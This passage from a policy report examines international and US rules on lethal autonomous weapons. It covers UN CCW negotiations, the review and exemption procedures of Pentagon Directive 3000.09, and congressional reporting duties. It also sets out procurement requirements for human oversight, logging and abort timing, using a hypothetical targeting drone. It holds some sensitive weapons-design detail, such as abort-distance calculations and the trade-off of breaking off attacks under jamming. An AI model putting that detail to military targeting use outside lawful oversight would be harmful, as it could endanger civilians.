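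Britain also suggested dropping "traceable". Its delegate said that the term normally refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than to finding the person responsible, and that "explainable" alone would be clearer. This seems wrong for an investigation. Without explaining the harvester's score, a log can show what the score was, which software version was running and which button the operator pressed, and this would often be more useful than an explanation.

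To get around the dispute, the Utrecht delegation proposed dropping the disputed labels while keeping their substance. In its view, the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects already covered predictability, and the paragraphs on understanding a weapon's capabilities and limitations largely covered explainability. Traceability had the least support elsewhere in the text, so the delegation suggested adding that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned.

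### What states kept and dropped in September 2026

On Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that kept the disputed terms but added some explanation of them. It now required states to ensure only that people could understand the weapon, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure, as In den Bosch told the meeting, according to the United Nations transcript. The draft also dropped the paragraph against making and transferring unlawful weapons, because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text.

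The GGE adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. Paragraph 25 contains the agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which depends on what the system is "capable of" doing without an operator. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" makes the definition very broad. In a network where many sensors can feed many weapons, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon and need its own legal review.

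According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair stated for the record before the adoption that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on its capability, not its intended purpose. On that reading, a drone with a setting that turns off operator approval is an autonomous weapon even while approval is on. The definition excludes weapons that attack a "specific group of targets", but the chair interpreted that phrase much as the US directive does, so the hypothetical drone is an autonomous weapon under both the definition and the directive.

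The requirement of human control remained, but its wording changed. In the December phrase, "human" came before both "judgement" and "control". Afterwards, at a meeting to prepare the November conference, the American delegate spoke of "control and human judgment", where "human" strictly describes only the judgment. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise both directly or indirectly. France's delegate still took the report to confirm that humans exercise control over these weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains the transcript of the meeting.

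The life-cycle provisions came out weaker. The chair told the same meeting that the report contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, but Human Rights Watch found that it no longer referred to design and development. France's delegate said it also left out legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system changing its own mission, technical details of testing, and the practical side of accountability. The missing reviews may be the most serious gap for a drone whose engineers retrain its classifier several times a year. The American delegate acknowledged that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modified weapons.

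References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also removed. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. It adds that the report no longer refers to ethical considerations and that its scope has narrowed from all international law to IHL. The December draft never contained the four words, so compared with that draft, the retreat on explainability is smaller than it looks. The chair's summary still includes a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This requirement helps a commander before launch but does not give an investigator the right to see a log.

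A few hours before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated how it interpreted the text. It said that the report created no new legal obligations and that each "must" applied to a state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations. It also said that references to control and human judgement did not require constant direct control in every phase of use, and that the report should not be read as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data ...".

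This is one state's reading and does not bind other states. It seems sound on source code and training data, since the December draft also contained no such requirement and encouraged only a voluntary exchange of practice on legal reviews. Its practical effect is also limited, because a government that does not have to give source code to its rivals can still demand it from its own supplier for its own testers.

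### The mandate of November 2026

The convention's seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ran over into the morning of Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. A clear majority backed a slower plan for a binding protocol by 2028.

Løvold (2026), who clearly favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording changed on the final night. At around two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

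According to the legal news service JURIST, the GGE now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The choice of the verb "elaborate" may matter less than it first seemed, because diplomats will argue over a text either way. The loss of an agreed aim is more serious. Work on a protocol with prohibitions would have had a fixed goal from the start, whereas a single state can now hold up a binding result at the end.

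The outcome imposed no new duties on states regarding autonomous drones. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

### Why states disagree

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence and that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions. Russia also says that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that war does. It agrees that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. But outsiders would then have no common standard for judging whether a particular drone lacked human control.

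The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST. Its delegate had argued in September that the group first needed several years of more detailed legal and technical work, perhaps in specialist subgroups. Meanwhile, the delegate said, states should voluntarily tell each other how they apply IHL to these weapons, to build confidence and transparency. The argument for more detailed work has some merit, since a treaty that didn't specify when a retrained drone counts as a new weapon would soon cause problems. But it is less persuasive because, according to Human Rights Watch, the United States helped weaken detailed provisions that most states were ready to accept.

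China's delegate supported the continued development of rules within the convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone. This position is compatible with a treaty but does not commit China to one. India wanted more time for structured discussion and warned against stigmatising the technology or hindering legitimate research.

Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST more cautiously describes the 98 as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. Most governments at the conference held that existing laws of war were not made for automated targeting decisions. Austria's delegate had warned earlier that without common rules each country would develop its own interpretation, and that another round of discussion would not settle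 what the last one had left open.

All sides in this dispute accept that IHL applies, but they disagree about whether rules that call for human judgement are specific enough to restrain a state that wants to leave more of that judgement to software. The harvester case suggests they often are not. A prosecutor could show that the commander had to take feasible precautions, but would struggle to show that these included asking for a test on farm machinery.

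The ICRC wants a treaty with two prohibitions, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The first would cover weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict. The second would cover weapons that deliberately target people, which an ICRC expert said reduce human life to data and algorithms. The hypothetical drone targets vehicles, so the second prohibition probably wouldn't cover it, even though the vehicles have crews. A software update that added "soldier" to its target labels would bring it under that prohibition. Whether the first prohibition would cover the drone depends on where the commander sends it, because its effects are much easier to predict in an evacuated valley than in a wheat field during the August harvest.

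The ICRC (2026) had asked states to launch negotiations on a protocol at the Review Conference. In August, its president and the UN secretary-general renewed their joint call for binding rules, arguing that weapons technology was developing at "record speed" and that the gap between what it can do and what the rules cover was widening (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

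Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will now have to work outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly has already taken up the subject and, in a non-binding resolution, called on the convention's members to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". Outside the convention, a majority could agree on a treaty that Russia or the United States could not veto, but it would bind only the states that joined. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks, because the convention brings together countries with different security interests and technical capabilities.

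### Military AI summits and the European Union

Governments have also made voluntary commitments at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles on human responsibility, chains of command, testing and training. The signatories include Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. No court can enforce such a declaration, but parliaments in the countries that signed can ask their governments what they have done to carry it out.

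The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but Article 2 excludes systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not cover the hypothetical drone's classifier, though it could apply to a civilian version if the maker sold the same software to a firm that counts traffic. The Act sets detailed duties on documentation, logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, and a defence ministry can still make these duties binding on a supplier by copying them into its contract.

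### Requirements, stages and legal force

The third column gives the wording of the December 2025 draft, which has no legal force of its own. The last column describes the international position in December 2026. National law, military orders and contracts may add further requirements.

| Requirement | Stage | Draft wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only lawful targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions | Mission planning; flight and attack | "may only" use in accordance with IHL | Binding under treaty and customary law |
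| Do not use a drone whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Mission planning | "prohibited" | Binding where it restates the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks |
| Limit targets, area, time and number of attacks | Mission planning | "should" | Recommended, though often the only practical way to obey the binding rules |
| Allow timely deactivation or self-destruction | Development; flight and attack | "should" | Recommended; people able to call off an unlawful attack have a binding duty to do so |
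| Review a new weapon's legality | Legal review | "should" | Binding on parties to Additional Protocol I; disputed for other states |
| Review a significantly modified weapon | Modification | "should" | No agreed threshold; absent from the September 2026 report |
| Test the drone in realistic conditions | Testing | "should" | Recommended; a party's legal review may depend on the results |
| Train commanders and operators on this weapon | Purchase and fielding | "should" | Recommended; states have a separate binding duty to teach their forces IHL |
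| Reduce bias in data and automation bias in users | Development; purchase and fielding | "should" | Recommended |
| Provide understandable interfaces | Development | "should" | Recommended |
| Make the software's outputs explainable | Development | None | No express duty |
| Keep logs that allow a reconstruction | Flight and attack; investigation | None | No express duty |
| Investigate possible violations and hold people accountable | Investigation | "must" | Binding, under existing duties to suppress violations of IHL |
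| Share source code or training data with other states | Any | None | No duty |

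## Getting national approval before development and before fielding

A state does not need approval from an international body to build or use an autonomous drone. Governments approve their own weapons, and the United States has published the most detailed procedure for doing so in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It is an internal order that officials and commanders have to follow, but the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

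### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, from design to use. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed drones, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It would therefore not cover an unarmed drone that used the invented drone's classifier to find vehicles for an artillery battery, even though the classifier's mistakes could kill the same people.

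Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, that this boundary is out of date. They want the department to count software as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and direct other weapons to attack them, although their aim is to speed up American use of autonomy. The current directive already covers part of the problem. It defines an operator as a person, so a drone that receives its targets from software alone cannot qualify as semi-autonomous. The software that assigns the targets is harder to classify because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons.

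### What the drone must be able to do

The central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use of force. This requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that don't need senior approval.

The interface must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. This matters most when a unit switches from one version of a drone to another. A soldier used to a drone that waits for approval may look away from the screen for ten seconds. If the new version attacks unless someone stops it, those ten seconds could be the only time the soldier had to intervene.

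The department also wants technology and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The right staff must be able to explain the technology, which an engineer could do with test results and a description of the training pictures, but the drone does not have to show the operator why a vehicle scored 0.91. The requirement varies with the possible consequences of a mistaken attack, and the directive does not define "relevant personnel". An auditor with access to the data sources could still discover that the training pictures contained no combine harvesters.

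No separate rule covers a drone that loses its radio link. The nearest provision requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its link cannot obtain input, so it may not leave its search area to chase tanks. But if the link fails while the drone is still within the area and the forty minutes, the provision does not clearly require it to stop, because that depends on whether the commander intended someone to be watching.

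The general duty to minimise failures also covers lost communications, because the directive's definition of a failure includes degraded communications and jamming. The directive defines "minimise" as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. It gives no figure for what is acceptable, so readers cannot tell whether a false alarm rate of 2%, for example, would pass.

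### Two reviews by senior officials

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, are among the three both times. Formal development starts after an early design review, or at a set milestone in the largest programmes. Fielding means making the weapon available for real operations. The department cannot avoid the review by calling the drone a prototype.

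| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the drone, its interface and the training allow it |
| Time, area and other limits | The design keeps attacks within them, or the drone stops or asks | No separate check |
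| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate check |
| Failures and tampering | The design reduces both | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can correct the software quickly |
| Operators' understanding | No separate check | Operators can understand the controls and have learned the drone's limits |
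| Legality | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

A working group supports the reviewers and tells programme managers whether their weapon needs a review. Its members come from the policy, engineering, purchasing, testing, legal and AI offices, and from the Joint Staff.

The first review is the better chance to catch the harvester problem, because that is when officials examine the risk to non-targets and the design can still change. They would have to ask what "open country" includes. If they approved the drone for open country in general, their approval would cover a flight over wheat in August.

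A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Adding "soldier" to the drone's target labels would surely require new approvals. Engineers could probably retrain the classifier on 5,000 new pictures of the same vehicles without them, though they would still have to test the new version. Many changes fall between these two cases, and the directive does not make clear which of them need new approvals.

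### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again with only equipment as targets;
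- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include a jammer that disables radios.

The exemption covers only the senior reviews. Exempt weapons still go through testing and legal review. The department's purchasing rules are also supposed to require a written record of why the exemption applies, once before development and again before fielding.

For other weapons, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The duties to test the weapon, check its legality and design it for human judgment still apply. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver, so a drone could stay in service for years without a senior review, even after the urgent need has passed.

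### The invented drone in three versions

The directive contains a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Officials first check whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or whether it is only for semi-autonomous use, then whether it fits a defensive exemption, and last whether it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. If every answer is no, the weapon needs review. Suppose the hypothetical drone is new and its makers offer three versions with the same aircraft and classifier.

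| Version | Category | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target | Semi-autonomous | None, provided it has no autonomous mode meant for use |
| A person supervises and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Both |
| It attacks alone | Autonomous | Both |

The version of the drone that waits for an operator's approval before attacking exits the flowchart at the first step, so it does not need senior review. This is sensible if the operator really chooses the target. But on a busy road, more than half of the vehicles the drone marked for approval could be civilian, and no senior official would have had to check whether the operator could tell them from military vehicles on the screen. The military service developing the drone would be responsible for that check.

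The exemption is also easy to lose. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If the makers include a mode that removes the approval step and intend soldiers to use it, the drone needs both reviews from the beginning. If they add the mode later, it needs the reviews then. A field commander may not switch the mode on without specific approval, because the directive requires that approval for any use or modification of an exempt weapon outside its exemption.

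The supervised version needs both reviews even though a person can stop every attack. It targets vehicles, but the exemptions for weapons aimed at equipment are for defence, and this drone goes out to find targets. The same airframe could be exempt if it circled a staffed base to intercept incoming drones while an operator watched. The target and place are more predictable in that case, and an object flying fast towards a base is unlikely to be a civilian.

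The version that attacks alone fits none of the exemptions. It still has a route to approval, because nothing in the directive prohibits it.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics have attacked the directive from opposite directions. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) wrote that the revision seemed designed to make it easier to add autonomous weapons to the arsenal. Lawfare reported that some leaders in the department had seen the earlier text as a bureaucratic barrier to building them at all. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense found the new version's flowchart and working group helpful, and the outlet reported no major new limits on development. These accounts are compatible, because a clear route to approval protects against carelessly developed weapons and also makes it easier for a programme manager to get a weapon fielded.

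The most common objection, that nobody has to approve each attack, is correct. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that human judgment under the directive means a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising offensive weapons of this kind, but the directive names the officials who can approve them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using them.

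Defenders reply that people still decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and that automated targeting can be more accurate and cause less harm to civilians. The US government made the second argument in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. The reply is convincing for a short flight over an evacuated valley, but over a road with buses, a judgment made at launch can be out of date within minutes. The directive leaves it to the commander to notice this and choose a shorter flight or a smaller area.

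Critics also complain that "appropriate" has no definition. The government answered in another 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, domain and situation. That is reasonable, since the crew of a missile interceptor has seconds to decide, while the operator of a loitering drone may have half an hour. If the right level varies, though, someone needs to write it down for each weapon. The directive tells reviewers to verify that the design allows appropriate judgment, but it does not expressly tell them to record what they took "appropriate" to mean.

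The reviews are not public, so outsiders could not read such a record anyway. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* called the department a "transparent global leader" on responsible policy. Later that year, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2024) found that officials still had not disclosed which systems had passed. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives the requests, stressed to Breaking Defense that there were "senior-level reviewers that are ultimately making the call". The public cannot judge whether those reviewers decide well without at least a list of approvals and refusals.

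### Where the directive stands in December 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the January 2023 text remains the latest one known, though the Pentagon could have issued a restricted update.

An earlier report that the Pentagon had dropped its requirement for appropriate human judgment seems to be wrong, or at least premature. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote in March that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement, but later that month the Congressional Research Service still described it as in force and dated the last update to January 2023. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the department used the January memo to tell suppliers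 to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that it would reconsider earlier restraints. The memo signals an intention to loosen the rules, but it did not amend the directive.

The June memorandum gives some idea of what may replace the present wording. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This could mean that it must be possible to stop a drone while it is operating, or only that engineers must be able to fix the software after it has hit the wrong vehicle. The update will need to specify when correction has to be possible.

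The change would affect more than the Pentagon's own staff, because the Pentagon's agreement with the AI company OpenAI refers to existing policy on human control, according to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

### What Congress must be told

Congress has added reporting duties in three successive annual defence laws, each called a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251*, passed in 2023, requires the defence secretary to brief the defence committees on any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, requires a yearly report until the end of 2029. It must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that received a waiver, those under review and those not approved. The second report is due on 31 December 2026.

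Most recently, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, added legal reviews to the yearly report and required that the committees be notified of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long it should last. This partly makes up for the directive's lack of a time limit. It is not publicly known whether the deputy secretary has ever granted a waiver.

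These laws mainly help members of the defence committees. The reports and notices must be unclassified, but the secretary may put details in a classified annex, and the laws do not require publication. The reporting requirements also follow the directive's categories. The version of the hypothetical drone that waits for human approval would not appear in the yearly report, however poor its interface, because it isn't an autonomous weapon. An exempt interceptor would not appear among the weapons that senior officials had approved.

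In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence law that largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to Liang, the draft would write the existing review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by revising its own order. Weapons would have to allow supervision and intervention, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also require a central record of failures and near misses.

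The unsupervised version of the invented drone would be hard to reconcile with such a law, and a drone without a radio would be even harder. The law's record-keeping requirement would help investigators, and the 2023 directive contains nothing as specific. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law. Even if it did, much of its effect would depend on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

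### New drone organisations and the old reviewers

While the directive was under revision, the Pentagon, whose secondary name is the Department of War, also began to reorganise the people who build and use drones. On 29 June 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth created the post of a single manager for uncrewed systems (Department of War, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026). The post covers both offensive and defensive systems, according to Williams's *Under new management* (2026).

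On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands normally direct operations, while the Army, Navy and other services develop weapons and train people. The new command would also have "service-like authorities" and is due to start work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It needs legislation, and the Pentagon intends to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December.

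Neither the manager nor the command is among the reviewers in the 2023 directive, and there is no public indication that either has taken over the reviewers' role. The under secretaries and the vice chairman should therefore still be the ones to approve an autonomous drone. The new command would more naturally submit drones for review than approve them. The directive already makes the head of Special Operations Command, alongside the services, responsible for designing and testing weapons and submitting them for review. A drone command with similar powers could do the same.

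That arrangement would be workable as long as the reviewers stayed outside it, because a command whose purpose is to field drones quickly has a strong incentive to judge its own drones ready. According to the planning memo that Vincent obtained, if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Nothing known about the memo suggests that those authorities include the power to approve weapons. But the secretary could transfer that power by revising the directive, unless Congress writes the reviews into law first.

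The volume of reviews may be a more immediate problem than the organisation chart. The Pentagon's drone group, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. CSIS reports that the request for fiscal 2027 was about $54 billion, some 240 times as much. Not all of that would buy weapons that need senior review, but a few officials with other jobs would have many more files to read and would be more tempted to use the waiver.

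### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain's rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936 (version 1.1, 13 November 2024). Its standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Britain's wider policy seeks meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's 2021 principles call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility.

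The rules that apply at the start of a project differ first in which weapons they cover. The American directive applies according to what a weapon does, so it covers a drone that follows a hand-written rule to attack any transmitter on certain frequencies. Rules written for AI may not cover such a drone, even though no person chooses the target.

All three countries review a weapon's legality at similar points, but under different rules. Britain and Australia are parties to Additional Protocol I, and Article 36 obliges them to assess a new weapon when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding. The directive also specifies which officials must approve the weapon and what they must verify about its interface and testing, which the protocol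 does not. This detail is the directive's main strength as a model for other states.

The standards leave commanders about equally free in how they use these drones. Australia did not join the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, and The Cove describes its position in the UN talks as permissive in form. Britain's phrase sounds stricter than the American one and would give a critic better grounds to object to an unsupervised flight over farmland at harvest, but it would not clearly forbid the same flight over an evacuated valley.

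An ally that bought the drone could not rely on American approval alone. Britain, for example, would have to carry out its own legal review, because Article 36 covers acquiring weapons as well as developing them. The American reviews are not public, so British lawyers would have to ask the US government or the manufacturer for the test results.

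## Writing the requirements, buying the software and documenting its training

British lawyers would have a better chance of getting those test results if Britain's contract for the drone had required the supplier to provide them. Many other things that people need for oversight also have to be settled before or during development, including the space for a radio antenna and the records that the drone makes.

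In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) advise militaries to write requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable" before inviting bids. They warn that a military that leaves its principles out of the requirements may find them difficult to add later. Goussac and Boulanin work at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and based the report on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop.

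### Turning oversight into requirements

"The drone shall remain under human oversight" is too vague to be a useful requirement, because no test could show that a drone had failed it. The table gives a vague and a testable wording for each of five requirements. They apply to the version of the invented drone that a person supervises and can stop, and the figures are also invented.

| Subject | Vague version | Testable version |
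|---|---|---|
| What the operator sees | "The operator has good awareness of the situation" | From selection to impact, the screen shows live video with the selected vehicle outlined, its label and score, the state of the link and the seconds left to abort. In trials, 9 out of 10 trained operators point to the right vehicle within 3 seconds |
| Stopping an attack | "The operator can abort at any time" | One control stops the attack. The drone starts to turn away within 0.7 seconds, and the operator has at least 10 seconds to decide after the selection appears |
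| Lost link | "The drone fails safely" | After 2 seconds without a signal, the drone starts no attack and breaks off any dive that it can still break off. If the link stays down for 5 minutes, it flies to a preset point and disarms |
| Operating limits | "The drone works only in suitable conditions" | The drone selects nothing outside its area or hours, when its position may be wrong by more than 50 metres, or when the picture is darker than a stated level |
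| Logging | "The drone keeps adequate records" | For each selection, the drone sends the operator's station the time, position, software version, picture, label and score. The station stores these with every command, in a format that the ministry can read without the supplier |

The drone has to transmit its records because it destroys itself when it strikes.

A requirement that the operator be able to abort an attack "at any time" is also physically impossible to meet. Suppose the drone dives at *v* metres a second, takes *t* seconds to respond to the operator, can accelerate sideways at *a* metres per second squared, and must stay *s* metres clear of the target. The operator then has to press the abort button while the drone is at least *vt* + *v*²/*a* + *s* metres away. At 30 metres a second, with *t* = 0.7, *a* = 15 and *s* = 40, the distance is 21 + 60 + 40 = 121 metres, or about 4 seconds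 before impact. Giving the operator ten seconds to decide adds 300 metres, so the drone has to select its target from at least 421 metres away.

If the engineers choose a dive speed of 50 metres a second, the same calculation gives 742 metres. The camera must then be good enough for an operator to tell a tank from a combine harvester at that distance. The engineers can fit a better lens or slow the dive during development, but after delivery the ministry may have to accept less time for the operator to think.

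If the drone must break off its attack when it loses its radio link, an enemy who can jam the radio can protect every tank in the area. Some officers would therefore want the drone to finish its dive. The official who sponsors the drone should make that choice openly in the requirements instead of leaving it to a programmer.

The drone cannot check some limits itself. It can measure its position and the light, but it has no sensor to detect whether it is harvest season or whether villagers have left. The requirements therefore need to assign these checks to the commander and oblige the supplier to list what the commander must look for.

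A limit on errors needs similar care. If the requirement is "no more than 2% false alarms", a supplier can meet it by averaging over thousands of ordinary cars, even if the system often misidentifies rarer vehicles. Changing it to "no more than 2% for each listed kind of civilian vehicle, including farm machinery" would require someone to photograph machines such as harvesters and test the system on them.

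### What the buyer may see and change

The contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which failures. Goussac and Boulanin argue that a state also needs its own way to test a supplier's claims, using either in-house experts or outside evaluators it trusts.

At a minimum, the ministry needs the right to run the software on its own pictures. Testers can then measure errors without knowing how the supplier built it. However, these tests would reveal the harvester problem only if a tester thought to include harvesters. With an inventory of the training pictures, testers could notice the gap in an afternoon.

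Suppliers understandably resist disclosing their training data, because good pictures are expensive and a competitor could save years of work by copying them. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that commercial secrecy limits transparency and that the problem needs more work. As a compromise, the ministry's experts or an independent laboratory could inspect the data on the supplier's premises under a duty of confidentiality. That duty should still allow them to share their findings with legal reviewers and accident investigators. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that the contract specify the documents legal reviewers need and provide for repeated reviews as the software changes.

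The right to change the software is separate from the right to see it. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon usually seeks rights to the data it needs to install, operate and maintain equipment and to train people on it, but these rights do not usually cover upgrades. In 2006 US government auditors reported that the Army and Air Force lacked rights to technical data for several systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, which limited their ability to change their maintenance plans. A ministry with only these usual rights could fly and repair the hypothetical drone but might depend on the original supplier, at the supplier's price, to train it on harvesters. The Pentagon published a guide to such rights in AI programmes in August 2025.

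When software is sold as a service, the supplier keeps updating the model, usually through a cloud platform, so the version that testers approved in March could be replaced by May. The buyer should be able to refuse an update until its own testers have checked it. American policy on large AI models is moving towards faster updates. In its January memo, the Department of War (2026) called for the latest models to reach its forces within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them.

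A drone also has parts from several companies, perhaps one for the aircraft, another for the camera and a third for the classifier. The same memo requires programme managers to insist on open interfaces, documented well enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) favours this kind of modular design because militaries buy hardware over decades, while the AI models in it may need updating within hours. Clear interfaces also let engineers develop and check each part separately.

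But checking each part separately does not test how the parts work together. If the ministry switches to a camera that renders greens and browns differently, the classifier's error rate may rise even though neither part is faulty. The contract should make one company responsible for the whole drone and require every supplier to announce changes before making them.

Fast purchasing makes such terms harder to negotiate. In Ukraine, units can buy directly from Brave1, a state-run online market with more than 1,000 products. Goussac and Boulanin write that products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, though few details are public. A brigade that needs drones next week is unlikely to negotiate access to training data, so the market's operators would have to make that access a condition of listing.

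Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including documents, test methods and acceptable error rates. This would also help smaller countries that import military AI and risk becoming dependent on the seller, a danger Arguello emphasises in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*. The proposal is sensible, but there is little evidence yet on how well it works. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how the states that are speeding up their purchases apply their own principles on responsible AI.

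### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers sometimes want limits of their own. Google decided not to seek further work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used its software to identify objects in drone footage, after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter. The AI company Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon, but under contract terms that prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

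The January memo gave officials 180 days to put its "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so lawful uses could include deploying a drone that attacks without human approval. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term within three days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February.

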